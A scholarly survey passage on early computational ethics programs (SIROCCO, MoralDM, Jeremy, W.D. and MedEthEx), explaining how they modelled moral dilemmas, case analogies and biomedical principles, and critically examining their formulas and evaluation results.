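The Board ends its opinions with a conclusion about what was ethical, so SIROCCO could have attempted at least crude verdicts, for example by finding the closest earlier case and repeating its result. McLaren chose to support human judgment instead, and *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* gives several reasons to be cautious about replacing it. Philosophers do not agree on the best ethical theory, and any theory is hard to turn into a program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. People's ethical premises also vary, are not fully understood and are often tied to religious beliefs.

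These reasons are less persuasive for engineering ethics than for ethics in general. The Board's members can decide about Engineer B without agreeing on a moral theory, because they share a code and can draw on earlier decisions. Researchers could try to predict the Board's verdicts with a program without claiming to have found the correct moral theory. Religious disagreement also seems a minor obstacle when the question is whether to tell a client about hazardous waste.

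The worry about simplification is stronger, but it also applies to SIROCCO's suggestions. If an encoder leaves out an event, the program could miss the most important precedent. An engineer who sees only provisions about confidentiality may decide differently from one who also sees those about public safety. Still, an engineer who receives the apartment case can read the opinion and reject the comparison, which he could not do if the program only answered "unethical".

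SIROCCO's method of matching cases is a good reason to withhold a verdict. It measured whether an earlier case was relevant, and a highly relevant case can support the opposite conclusion. If Engineer B had told the client everything he suspected and urged an analysis, most of the story would have stayed the same and the apartment case would still have been worth reading, but the Board's main complaint against him would have disappeared. To give a verdict, the program would have needed a way to judge how much that one change mattered, and its measure of how well cases matched did not provide one.

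### The ethics tutor

Students were among SIROCCO's intended users from the start, and in the mid-2000s McLaren planned to base an intelligent ethics tutor on one of his two programs. A list of precedents is more useful than a verdict to a student learning to analyze cases, because the student is meant to find and explain the relevant differences. Ilya Goldin, Ashley and Rosa Pinkus had introduced PETE, a separate program for teaching ethics, in 2001.

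The planned tutor does not seem to have become a published classroom system. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) cites McLaren's own tutoring research, but that work deals with other subjects, including whether polite feedback from web-based tutors helps students learn and how to recognize creative turns in students' online discussions.

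## How MoralDM predicted people's choices from protected values and analogy

MoralDM took two-option dilemmas from psychology experiments and predicted which option people would choose. Its builders counted a prediction as correct when it matched what most participants chose.

### Values that people refuse to trade

In one of these experiments, the psychologists Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a convoy of food trucks on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending the convoy to a second camp with more refugees would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. According to *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision Making* (2011), a book chapter about the program, 63 percent of the participants chose not to divert the convoy, even though diverting it would save more lives.

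Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, explain this result with protected values, an idea they take from Baron and Spranca. A protected value, or sacred value, is one that people refuse to trade against others whatever the consequences, and human life is a common example. People who hold such a value think mainly about their own actions and are less affected by the number of lives at stake, so causing 100 deaths may seem as wrong to them as causing 1,000.

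Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, rejects the explanation that people give protected values infinite weight, because such people would have to spend all their effort on these values and neglect everything else. A protected value is still stricter than one of Ross's prima facie duties, since Ross thought a large enough good could justify breaking a promise.

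How an action causes harm also affects people's choices. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, describe two dilemmas from a study by Waldmann and Dieterich. In both, a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant. In the first, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the second, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill only that guest. Participants generally accepted throwing the bomb but not throwing the guest, although one person would die either way. MoralDM therefore needed to represent both the size of the outcomes and how an action produced them.

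### From a story to two utilities

A person rewrote Ritov and Baron's convoy dilemma in simplified English because the program could not process the original wording. The short sentences stated that 1,000 people in the second camp will die, that "you" can save them by ordering the convoy to go there, and that the order will cause 100 deaths in the first camp. A language system called EA NLU then turned these sentences into predicate calculus, a notation of formal logic. When a word or phrase had several possible meanings, EA NLU listed them and the experimenter chose one.

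Dehghani and his colleagues used this system partly to guard against what they call tailorability. Researchers who encode every scenario by hand can, even without meaning to, choose the representation that makes their program succeed. EA NLU served several projects and drew on a large existing store of everyday knowledge, so it left them less room to do this. Much simplified, it produced these statements for the convoy:

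- You can choose between giving the order and doing nothing.
- If you choose to do nothing, 1,000 people die.
- If you choose the order, you save them.
- The order causes 100 other people to die.

The simplified text never mentions doing nothing as an option. EA NLU inferred it from the fact that "you" could either give the order or not.

The program then gave each option a utility, a number for how good its consequences were. It counted each person saved as +1 and each death as −1. The order saves 1,000 people and kills 100, for a utility of 900. Doing nothing has the opposite effects and a utility of −900. The two utilities differ by 1,800, twice the net difference of 900 lives, because the calculation counts each person as a gain under one option and a loss under the other.

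### How large a difference has to be before it matters

To model people's reduced attention to numbers, the group borrowed an engineering method called order-of-magnitude reasoning, which replaces exact quantities with rough comparisons. In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues repeat another researcher's comparison of the method to a balance that can be more or less precise. If the balance is coarse enough, 100 grams and 110 grams register as equal.

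In MoralDM, a number *k* between 0 and 1 set the coarseness. For two utilities *A* and *B*, the program used three relations:

- *A* is close to *B* if |*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|)
- *B* is greater than *A* if |*A*| ≤ *k* × |*B*|
- *A* is distant from *B* if |*A* − *B*| > *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|)

A higher *k* makes more pairs count as close. The program first set *k* to 1 − |*a* / *b*|, where *a* and *b* were the two utilities. It calculated an adjustment, ε, which was *k* / (1 − *k*) if *k* was below ½ and (1 − *k*) / *k* otherwise. If the dilemma involved a protected value, the program raised *k* by ε, which made it less sensitive to the numbers. If not, it lowered *k* by ε.

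Dehghani and colleagues' account of the convoy does not follow from their formulas. They correctly start *k* at 0, but they give ε as 1. They say the protected value of life then raises *k* to 1, and they conclude that 900 and −900 are close. When *k* is 0, ε is 0 / (1 − 0), which is 0, so *k* stays at 0. Even if *k* were 1, the limit for "close to" would be 1 × 900, and the gap is 1,800. A positive and a negative utility can never be close under this definition, because the gap is always larger than the magnitude of either number.

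The mistake would change the program's prediction. When two utilities were distant, MoralDM chose the option with the higher utility, even if a protected value was involved. By the printed formulas, it would therefore have chosen to divert the convoy, but in the published result it chose to do nothing. Presumably the program calculated something other than what the papers describe. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* contains the same example, and Dehghani repeated it without correction in his dissertation a year later.

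The formulas do behave as intended if both numbers have the same sign. Suppose the program compared only the deaths, 100 if the convoy changes course and 1,000 if it does not:

1. The starting value of *k* is 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9, and ε is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.
2. With a protected value, *k* rises to about 1.01. This is slightly above the permitted maximum, but capping it at 1 changes nothing. The limit is then 1,000, the difference is 900, and the numbers are close.
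3. Without a protected value, *k* falls to about 0.79. The limit is about 789, so the numbers are distant.

However, the result would be the same for almost any pair of numbers. The formula for the starting value always puts the difference at the limit for "close to", so raising *k* makes the numbers close and lowering it makes them distant. Even one death and a million deaths would count as close once a protected value was involved. As Dehghani and colleagues report it, Baron and Spranca found that people become less sensitive to quantity, not that they ignore it completely.

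The program also adjusted *k* for how an action caused harm, the only other factor that could change the result. In the bomb dilemmas, people are more willing to count lives when they act on the bomb than on a guest. The procedure in Dehghani's dissertation fits this because it lowers *k* for actions on the thing that causes the harm, but the main 2008 paper describes the opposite adjustment. This discrepancy doesn't affect the convoy example, because the researchers found no difference in causal structure between its two options.

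### Rules and analogies

Two modules then worked on the dilemma in parallel. The first applied rules:

- If no protected value is involved, choose the option with the higher utility.
- If a protected value is involved and the utilities are distant, choose the option with the higher utility.
- If a protected value is involved and the utilities are not distant, choose the option that does not violate the protected value.

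Only the third rule can select an option with lower utility. The convoy dilemma involves a protected value, and the program had classified the utilities as close, so the third rule applied and the module chose to do nothing.

But people die in the convoy dilemma whichever option one chooses, so it isn't obvious which option preserves the protected value. The code in Dehghani's dissertation settles this by selecting inaction. The program recognized protected values from a list of ten that its builders had entered by hand, including people dying, fish becoming extinct, forests being cleared and factory workers being dismissed. Several of these correspond directly to scenarios in the tests.

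The second module looked for an analogy with a dilemma MoralDM had already solved. It used the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people compare situations by aligning their relations. According to the theory, causal relations matter more in an analogy than similarities between objects. The engine therefore ranks matches higher when they preserve whole systems of connected relations.

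One stored dilemma concerned road safety. A program saves 50 lives a year in one area, and the same money could save 200 lives in another, but then the 50 would be lost. Money and food trucks have little in common, but the engine could align the two stories:

| Road safety (solved) | Convoy (new) |
|---|---|
| Transferring the money | Ordering the convoy to the second camp |
| The transfer saves 200 people | The order saves 1,000 people |
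| The transfer costs 50 lives | The order costs 100 lives |
| Leaving the money where it is | Doing nothing |
| Decision: leave the money | ? |

The solved case contains a decision that the new case lacks. The engine fills such gaps with candidate inferences, and here the inference was that the decision should be to do nothing.

The module accepted an inference only if the two cases were similar enough and the utilities in both had the same order-of-magnitude relation. After comparing the new dilemma with every solved one, it chose the option supported by the largest number of accepted analogies. In a tie, it chose the option whose supporting cases were, on average, more similar to the new dilemma.

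If the two modules agreed, MoralDM gave their answer. If only one reached an answer, the program used that one, and if neither did, it gave none. In 2008, MoralDM followed the rules when the modules disagreed. Dehghani changed this in his dissertation so that a very similar solved case could override the rules. The program could store each solved dilemma, so dilemmas solved with the rules could serve as the first cases for analogy.

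### Comparing the program with people's answers

The 2008 paper includes two experiments that compare the whole program's choices with those of most participants. The first used eight scenarios from the two psychology studies, and EA NLU translated all of them. The second used twelve scenarios from Ritov and Baron. The table gives the number of correct predictions.

| | MoralDM | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
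|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (8 scenarios) | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Second experiment (12 scenarios) | 11 | 8 | 11 |

The analogy module missed one scenario in the first experiment because its memory was still empty, and two more because no solved case had a similar causal structure. In one of those two, a torpedo would kill six soldiers, and destroying it would kill three others.

MoralDM matched people's choices in all eight scenarios, but Dehghani and colleagues also report that people chose the option with the lower utility every time. A program with the single rule "choose the lower utility" would also have scored eight out of eight. The reported significance level of *p* < 0.005 fits the chance of guessing eight coin tosses correctly, which is 1 in 256. The test therefore makes lucky guessing unlikely, but it doesn't show that MoralDM predicted people's choices any better than one fixed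 rule would.

It is also uncertain whether people chose the option with lower utility every time. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* says only that they often did. In the companion paper *MoralDM*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues describe the paired options as having equal utilities. Participants in Waldmann and Dieterich's study also generally accepted throwing the bomb onto the patio, which saves more people than it kills.

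In the second experiment, the rules failed on four scenarios, and analogy gave the right answer for three of them. In one scenario, about Israeli settlements, the program had no rule that made Israeli land a protected value for Israelis, but analogy could draw on other scenarios, such as one in which people treated a nature preserve as protected. This is good evidence that analogy can fill gaps in a set of rules. But analogy alone did as well as the whole program, so this experiment gives no evidence that the rules were needed once there were enough solved cases.

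Blass and Forbus later noted that, apart from the cases they took from Waldmann and Dieterich, the group's dilemmas always had "do nothing" as the right answer. If this includes all twelve of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, as it seems to, a program that always did nothing would have got all twelve right in the second experiment, one more than MoralDM. The analogy module's task would also have been easy, because every solved case in its memory would have had the same answer.

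Two details of the procedure weaken the results further. EA NLU could not translate eight of the twelve scenarios, so the researchers encoded those by hand and lost much of their protection against tailoring the encodings to get the desired results. Dehghani explains in his dissertation that he set the minimum similarity for an analogy at 0.45 after trying several values on four scenarios from the test set.

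In the third experiment, the group tested whether the analogy module improved with experience. They built 254 libraries of solved cases, one for each possible selection of one to seven of the eight scenarios from the first experiment. They then ran the module with each library on the scenarios that library did not contain. With larger libraries, the module gave more correct answers (*r* = 0.97) and failed to answer less often (*r* = −0.95). Wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 percent, but the change was not statistically significant.

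The program therefore learned to answer more often, but not to make fewer mistakes. The evidence for the correlations is weaker than they suggest, because each compares only seven library sizes and all 254 libraries reuse the same eight scenarios. The largest size had only eight tests, so its 25 percent error rate represents two wrong answers.

### The same dilemmas in Iran

Dehghani gave 270 students in Iran four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, including the convoy dilemma and one about causing some species of fish to die out to save others. About two-thirds of them treated human life as a protected value. According to the theory, these students should have left the convoy alone, but 79 percent of them diverted it. In the fish dilemma, 81 percent of those with a protected value also chose to act. Many explained that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified.

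Dehghani concluded that these participants were following a different moral rule that permits sacrificing something sacred to save more of what is sacred. He added the rule to MoralDM, and the program then matched the Iranian majority in all four dilemmas. This shows that the program was easy to extend, but the match isn't a prediction, because he wrote the rule after seeing the answers. The new rule also selects the option with the higher utility, so in these dilemmas it gives the same answers as counting lives. The evidence for a separate rule comes from the reasons participants gave.

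Dehghani ran a better test in a set of experiments with traditional stories. In third grade, Iranian children read about a farmer who finds a railroad blocked by a landslide while a train is approaching. He could run to the station, but instead he sets fire to his coat and stands in front of the train to stop it. Dehghani wrote three new versions of the story and asked Iranians and Americans what the man should do. One changed only the details, replacing the train and the landslide with a bus and a collapsed bridge. Another kept the details but added that the man would become famous and might receive a cash prize. The third made both changes.

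Dehghani then gave MoralDM the original story to represent Iranians and removed it to represent Americans. With the story in memory, the program recommended risking one's life only if the man's intention had the same moral value as the farmer's.

| Version | Iranians who chose the risk | Program with the story | Americans who chose the risk | Program without the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different details | 83% | Take the risk | 46% | Run to the station |
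| Fame and money | 56% | Run to the station | 37% | Run to the station |
| Both changes | 47% | Run to the station | 48% | Run to the station |

The large difference between Iranians and Americans in the first row supports the idea that people reason from stories they know. Dehghani reports that the program matched the Iranian results, and it did reproduce their main pattern: the story still affected choices when only its details changed. But a majority of Iranians still chose the risk in the version with fame and money, so the program's prediction for that version was wrong by the standard of the earlier experiments. Because the program gives a single answer for each dilemma, it cannot represent an almost even split like the Americans' 48 percent.

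### Retrieving and generalizing cases

MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every case in its memory, which would take too long with a memory as large as a person's. In 2015, Kenneth Forbus, who helped build the original program, and Joseph Blass added a retrieval step called MAC/FAC. It first quickly compares how often each kind of thing appears in the new dilemma and in each stored case, then passes up to three of the best candidates to the Structure-Mapping Engine to compare in detail.

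The quick comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the matching counts and adds up the results. Suppose the description of the new case, in which someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, mentions bombs twice, throwing once and guests twice. If the stored case about throwing a guest onto the bomb mentions bombs once, throwing once and guests three times, the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9. A stored case about redirecting a runaway trolley mentions none of these and scores 0. Yet the trolley case may be the better precedent, because redirecting a trolley causes harm in a similar way to throwing a bomb.

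To reduce this problem, Blass and Forbus used a program called SAGE, which merges similar cases into generalizations. SAGE records how often each fact occurs in the merged cases and ignores the rarer facts in later comparisons. If only one of four merged cases includes a bomb, the bomb has a frequency of one quarter and SAGE may ignore it, but SAGE keeps a causal pattern that all four share.

They tested the program on eight dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich, arranged in four pairs like the two about the bomb. In each pair, people accept the action in one dilemma and reject it in the other. This fits the principle of double effect, which permits causing harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but not as the means of preventing it. These dilemmas were a much better test than the earlier ones, because the program could no longer succeed by always choosing to do nothing, and the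 most similar-looking case was usually the wrong one to follow.

For each dilemma, Blass and Forbus built libraries from every combination of the other seven. They compared three conditions, in which the program retrieved only generalizations, only single cases, or both. As a baseline, they had the program compare the new dilemma with every stored case.

With up to four stored cases, the three conditions did about equally well. With five to seven, generalizations alone did better than the other two conditions and matched the exhaustive baseline exactly. With seven stored cases, the program solved every dilemma in both conditions that used generalizations. With single cases alone, it approached 100 percent at four stored cases, then fell to 75 percent at seven. Blass and Forbus explain the fall in the paper's supplementary material. A library of four was likely to contain a suitable case,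 and the program could check nearly all of its cases. In a larger library, misleading cases could use up both of the program's retrieval attempts before it reached a suitable one.

In this experiment, the program could give only the right answer or none, because it rejected any analogy that contradicted facts it already had about the new dilemma. It could check for contradictions because every solved case came with a justification as well as a decision. For the bomb on the patio, the justification included the fact that the harm was not the means of saving the nine people. Before looking for an analogy, the program used rules to work out the same kinds of facts about the new dilemma.

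As Blass and Forbus say, the program followed the principle of double effect without receiving it explicitly, but it did receive the distinction on which the principle depends. It had to learn that this distinction mattered more than bombs and trolleys, which is a smaller achievement than discovering the distinction in the stories. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary and hope that a later program will also learn such facts by generalizing.

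They also report that their exhaustive baseline outperformed the original MoralDM with libraries of one to six cases. They say the eight dilemmas are the same ones the group used in 2008, but the 2008 dilemmas came from two studies and these came from one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from different test cases.

### Learning one person's norms

The group's next goal was a program that could learn what a particular person thinks is right. Blass (2016) set out a plan for his doctoral thesis in *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*. A user would tell the program a moral story in ordinary language. The program would collect similar stories from other people and ask the user which of them illustrated the same principle. It would then generalize from the stories the user accepted and use the rejected ones to find the limits of the principle.

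Such stories leave out much that readers take for granted, so Blass also planned to have the program fill in missing steps by repeated analogy with everyday situations. If someone in a story drops a brick on another person, the program should infer first that the victim was hurt and then that he became unhappy. Blass would consider an area of morality mastered once new stories stopped changing the main facts of the program's generalizations and its judgments consistently matched the user's.

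This would make the program more than a model of human psychology, because Blass wanted autonomous machines to act on what they had learned. In the supplement to their 2015 paper, he and Forbus imagine a self-driving car that must either hit a child or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. They argue that the car should do what its passenger would have done, unless the passenger is a criminal or psychopath, because such people should not be able to program machines to advance their own interests at others' expense. Blass's test of mastery could not be used to enforce that exception, since a program that accurately learned a psychopath's norms would pass.

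## From the principles of biomedical ethics to numbers

MedEthEx was the third program that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built to find the right action in a dilemma. The first two were Jeremy, which added up pleasure, and W.D., which scored actions on Ross's duties.

### Jeremy and W.D.

Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, let users describe the effects of an action in words instead of numbers. For each person affected, they chose one phrase from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable" and another from "very likely" to "not very likely", and the program converted the phrases into scores. If two actions tied for the highest total, it presented both as equally right.

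Suppose a joke would very likely amuse three people in an office somewhat and very likely humiliate a fourth. Jeremy calculates 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4 for the three and −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 for the fourth, for a total of 0.8. If keeping quiet scores 0, the program recommends telling the joke. This is partly because the scale stops at −2. If it went down to −10, the humiliation would count as −8 and the program would recommend keeping quiet. But with eleven amused colleagues, it would recommend the joke again. However low the scale goes, enough amused colleagues would outweigh the humiliation as long as the program adds up everyone's pleasure.

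Anderson and colleagues had no complaint about Jeremy as a program, but they rejected the theory it followed. They argued that, given the same information, a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, since it does the arithmetic strictly, is impartial and can consider every possible action. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, explain that the theory ignores rights and what people deserve for their past behavior. Jeremy accepted only information about the future, so a user could not enter that the fourth colleague had been promised there would be no more jokes.

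W.D., named after Ross's initials, could represent such a promise because fidelity is one of Ross's seven duties. The team also preferred Ross's duties to a fixed ranking. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson criticizes Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics for using such a ranking. The highest duty in a ranking is absolute, but she thinks any duty may have to give way in some situation.

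Without a ranking, the program needs another way to combine the scores. The obvious one is to weight each duty's score and add them up, but Anderson and colleagues concluded that weights could not capture how the duties are related. For their next program, they looked for a smaller set of duties and a different way to combine them.

### Four principles instead of seven duties

They found the smaller set in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. It contains four principles:

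- respect for autonomy: do not interfere with a patient's effective control over his own care
- nonmaleficence: do not harm the patient
- beneficence: promote the patient's welfare
- justice: distribute the services and burdens of health care fairly

The last three principles correspond to duties on Ross's list. Respect for autonomy is an addition that reflects a change in medicine, from doctors deciding for their patients to patients taking a more active part.

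Anderson and colleagues give five reasons for choosing biomedical ethics. Four duties are easier to manage than seven, and one member of the team already had a background in the field. Health care workers usually have the information needed to judge whether a duty is involved and how strongly. Biomedical ethicists agree about particular cases more often than ethicists in other applied fields. The need for advice was also growing, because research kept producing new dilemmas and the baby boomers were approaching the age when people face end-of-life decisions.

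Most of these are reasons for starting in medicine, and they would hold even if the four principles were a poor account of medical ethics. The Andersons later suggested that there is more agreement in medicine because its goal, the patient's best possible health, is itself ethically defensible. In business or law the goal may be profit or the acquittal of a guilty client, and ethics only limits how people pursue it.

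A later team that designed an advisory algorithm for hospitals made the same choice for similar reasons. According to *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, principlism provides factors that recur across many types of case and are easy to translate into machine-readable values.

MedEthEx used three of the four principles, leaving out justice. In its dilemma, a patient refuses treatment that would benefit him, so the conflict is between his good and his choice. Justice would be relevant if, for example, his refusal kept him in a bed that somebody else needed. Anderson and colleagues left such cases for later work, partly to find out whether bioethicists agree about justice enough for a program to learn from their answers.

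### When a refusal is fully autonomous

A competent patient can still make a decision that is not fully his own. Anderson and colleagues took three conditions for a fully autonomous decision from a textbook of biomedical ethics:

1. The patient sufficiently understands his medical situation and what will probably happen without treatment.
2. He is sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money.
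3. He is sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, an irrational fear, the influence of a drug he is taking, or values he will probably not keep.

The word "sufficiently" leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies the conditions. Almost every seriously ill patient is somewhat afraid, and few understand their illness as well as their doctors do. The remark about changing values also makes the history of a belief important. A man who has refused medication on religious grounds all his life can meet the third condition, but it is harder to tell whether a man who adopted the same belief last week, after a frightening diagnosis, meets it.

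### What the scores meant

MedEthEx needed one number per duty for each of the two actions. The values ranged from −2, a serious violation, to +2, the greatest satisfaction, and the team defined what each value meant for this dilemma.

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will likely prevent severe harm | The action will likely improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The professional accepts a refusal she believes is fully autonomous |
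| +1 | It will likely prevent some harm | It will likely improve it somewhat | She accepts a refusal she believes is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | It will likely neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| −1 | It will likely cause some harm that was preventable | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | She tries again to change the patient's mind |
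| −2 | It will likely cause severe harm that was preventable | The other action would likely have improved it significantly | Not used |

The dilemma limits autonomy to three values. The value is never 0 because the patient's choice is always at stake, and it is never −2 because neither action forces treatment on him.

The team's main example is a patient with an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 for nonmaleficence, +2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the same duties. Anderson and colleagues hold that the doctor should accept, because the patient's decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

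The scores for harm and benefit mirror each other, because choosing one action means losing whatever good the other would do. Three facts about the patient therefore define a case: the harm at stake (severe, moderate or absent), the possible benefit (large, moderate or absent), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, the number the team reports.

The scheme is simple enough for a busy professional to use, but each number omits a lot of detail. Anderson and colleagues say they combined a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level. Likelihood, which Jeremy scored separately, appears only in the word "likely", so the definitions do not specify how to score a one-in-ten chance of death. The autonomy scores omit the most detail. A patient who is slightly misinformed and a patient whose judgment is badly clouded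 by pain both count as less than fully autonomous, and accepting either patient's refusal scores +1.

MedEthEx also defines nonmaleficence differently from the book. Beauchamp and Childress define it as the duty not to inflict harm and place the prevention of harm under beneficence. In MedEthEx, a doctor who respects the religious patient's wishes receives −2 for causing harm, although the infection kills the patient. If the team had followed the book, accepting a refusal would rarely have violated nonmaleficence, and the program would have had to represent most of these conflicts with two duties.

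### Why adding up the scores fails

Adding the scores for the religious patient gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 for trying again and −2 − 2 + 2 = −2 for accepting, so trying again scores higher even though the team considers it the wrong action.

Weights do not solve the problem. Another patient in the team's examples has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that the cancer is gone. Trying again scores +1, +1 and −1, accepting scores −1, −1 and +1, and the team holds that the doctor should try again. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy:

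- Accepting wins for the religious patient only if 3*a* is greater than 4(*n* + *b*), so autonomy must weigh at least a third more than the other two duties combined.
- Trying again wins for the cancer patient only if *a* is less than *n* + *b*, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two combined.

No weights satisfy both conditions, which supports the team's decision to abandon weights. But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +9 instead of +2, plain addition would give the team's answer for both patients. The team treats full autonomy as decisive, but it earns only one extra point on their scale. MedEthEx avoided this problem by learning a rule with a separate minimum for each duty.

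### Questions that lead to the scores

The ethicist who trained the program entered the levels directly, rating each duty from "very satisfied" to "very violated". Anderson and colleagues did not expect a doctor or nurse to do this unaided, so they designed an interface that determined the levels from the user's answers to questions.

Each duty had its own finite-state automaton, which works much like a flowchart. The program starts at one question and the user's answer determines the next, until the path ends in a score or a request for more information. The team wrote this knowledge into the interface with the help of ethicists. For autonomy, a path might run as follows:

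1. Does the patient understand what will probably happen without the treatment? If not, his refusal is not fully autonomous, and accepting it scores +1.
2. If he does, is someone pressing him to refuse, or can he not afford the treatment? If so, the score is again +1.
3. If not, is he in pain, affected by medication or acting on a fear that may pass? If so, the score is +1. If not, it is +2. If the user does not know, the program asks her to find out.

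Once the interface had all the scores, the program applied its learned rule and reported the preferable action, if there was one.

The team built an advisor before an autonomous machine partly because such questions needed a person to answer them. An advisor could also serve a small group of users in a limited set of situations, the public would probably accept it more easily, and it could return a dilemma to its user when ethicists disagreed.

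A good interface makes scoring more consistent, because two nurses who give the same answers get the same numbers. Nurses may still disagree about whether the patient understands, and the program cannot check either judgment.

### A checklist without a theory?

The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert gave principlism its name in order to attack it. They argued that each of the four "principles" is only a heading for a collection of considerations, some of them only superficially related, and not a guide to action. They also argued that the principles have no systematic relationship to one another, and that conflicts between them cannot be resolved because no single moral theory underlies them all. They preferred a system of ordinary moral rules and ideals that Gert had been developing since the 1960s.

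Conflicts between the principles were common in practice. The First Things review *A Matter of Principles?* recounts that people who analyzed cases with the principles usually found that respect for persons clashed with beneficence, and had to balance the two as best they could. The reviewer still credits the approach with considerable benefits for teaching.

Beauchamp and Childress answered that the principles are a starting point, which people develop by specification and balancing. Specifying a principle means narrowing it into a rule about who should do what in which circumstances. "Respect autonomy", for example, becomes "follow a patient's advance directive once he can no longer decide". Balancing means judging which principle weighs more in a particular case and giving reasons, such as that no better alternative is available and that the doctor is infringing the outweighed principle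 as little as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Beauchamp and Childress also came to recognize an important role for casuistry in forming and applying the principles.

This is a fair answer to the objection that the principles are empty, since a specified principle guides action. But it deals less well with the objection about conflicts, because two people can carefully follow the advice on balancing and still disagree.

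MedEthEx carries out both parts of the answer. Its table of scores specifies three principles for a single dilemma, and critics can inspect the learned rule that replaces case-by-case balancing. But the rule was learned from ethicists' judgments about cases. The principles served mainly to sort the facts of each case into columns, which Clouser and Gert could reasonably describe as using them as a checklist.

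A complete checklist may be enough for a program that only has to give good advice. But suppose a doctor has promised the religious patient not to bring up the antibiotic again. Ross's duty of fidelity would cover the promise, but MedEthEx leaves that duty out, so its scores are the same whether or not the doctor made the promise.

### The utilitarian objection

In *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) object to the choice of Ross over utilitarianism. The Andersons had argued that a theory of several duties reflects the complexity of moral decisions, combines the strengths of theories based on consequences and theories based on rights, and allows for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock reply that the last point begs the question. People do make exceptions to the pursuit of the greatest happiness, but utilitarians dispute whether those exceptions are justified,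 so a moral theory has to settle that question and cannot assume an answer.

The objection applies equally to the team's case against Jeremy, since a utilitarian can answer that the intuition against killing one person to save five is wrong.

Lucas and Comstock defend "satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism", in which an action is right if its consequences for happiness are good enough, even if they are not the best possible. In a draft of *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, they imagine a medical agent called HedonMed that follows this theory. It would value autonomy because people are happier when they control their own lives, and would override a patient's choice on the rare occasions when his welfare required it. When it lacked the time or information to calculate, it would fall back on rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties. Lucas and Comstock concede that the necessary technology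 does not exist and that, for now, a machine should start from such rules.

The charge of begging the question is much weaker because Lucas and Comstock rely on intuitions too. They would set HedonMed's initial values to match expert judgments, and ask where else anyone could begin. They also defend their theory by pointing out that it gives the intuitively correct answer in well-established cases, including the Andersons' example of a robot that reminds a patient to take her medication. If agreement with intuition supports their theory, disagreement must be some evidence against Jeremy's theory.

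Cases where the two approaches agree cannot show which is better. They should disagree about the religious patient, because a utilitarian agent would have a strong reason to try again in order to save the patient's life. Lucas and Comstock do not work through such a case, and in a note to the draft they set aside the question of how far a machine's decisions must agree with a patient's religious views. They observe that the Andersons' robot apparently never overrides a fully autonomous decision. This is in tension with Susan Anderson's view that no duty is absolute, since in this dilemma even a preventable death does not outweigh a fully autonomous refusal.

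Both sides also have to defend putting numbers on moral considerations at all. Lucas and Comstock illustrate the worry with a man who arrives fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. The friend would be right to take offense at any sum. Lucas and Comstock answer that patients also resist when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from 1 to 10, yet usually settle on a number or a range that satisfies them.

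The Andersons have a further defense, which Lucas and Comstock miss because they describe the robot as adding its scores together. Adding scores makes a point of harm equal in value to a point of autonomy. MedEthEx checks each duty against its own minimum, so its users only have to put the levels of each duty in the right order, such as severe harm, moderate harm and no harm, from lowest to highest.

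## How MedEthEx learned a decision rule from four judged cases

Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four cases in which a patient refuses treatment. For each case, they entered the scores of both actions and the answer they considered correct.

- The religious patient with the deadly infection refuses an antibiotic, and the doctor should accept.
- A patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug that could only relieve some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumors that it is unsafe. His refusal is not fully autonomous, but the drug would do so little good that the doctor should accept.
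- The cancer patient who believes that he is free of the disease refuses chemotherapy, and the doctor should try again.
- A patient with a large, noncancerous growth on his face refuses simple and safe surgery. After years of rejection, he believes that being an outcast is his lot in life. His doctor thinks that he refuses because he is depressed, and that surgery could vastly improve his life. The doctor should try again.

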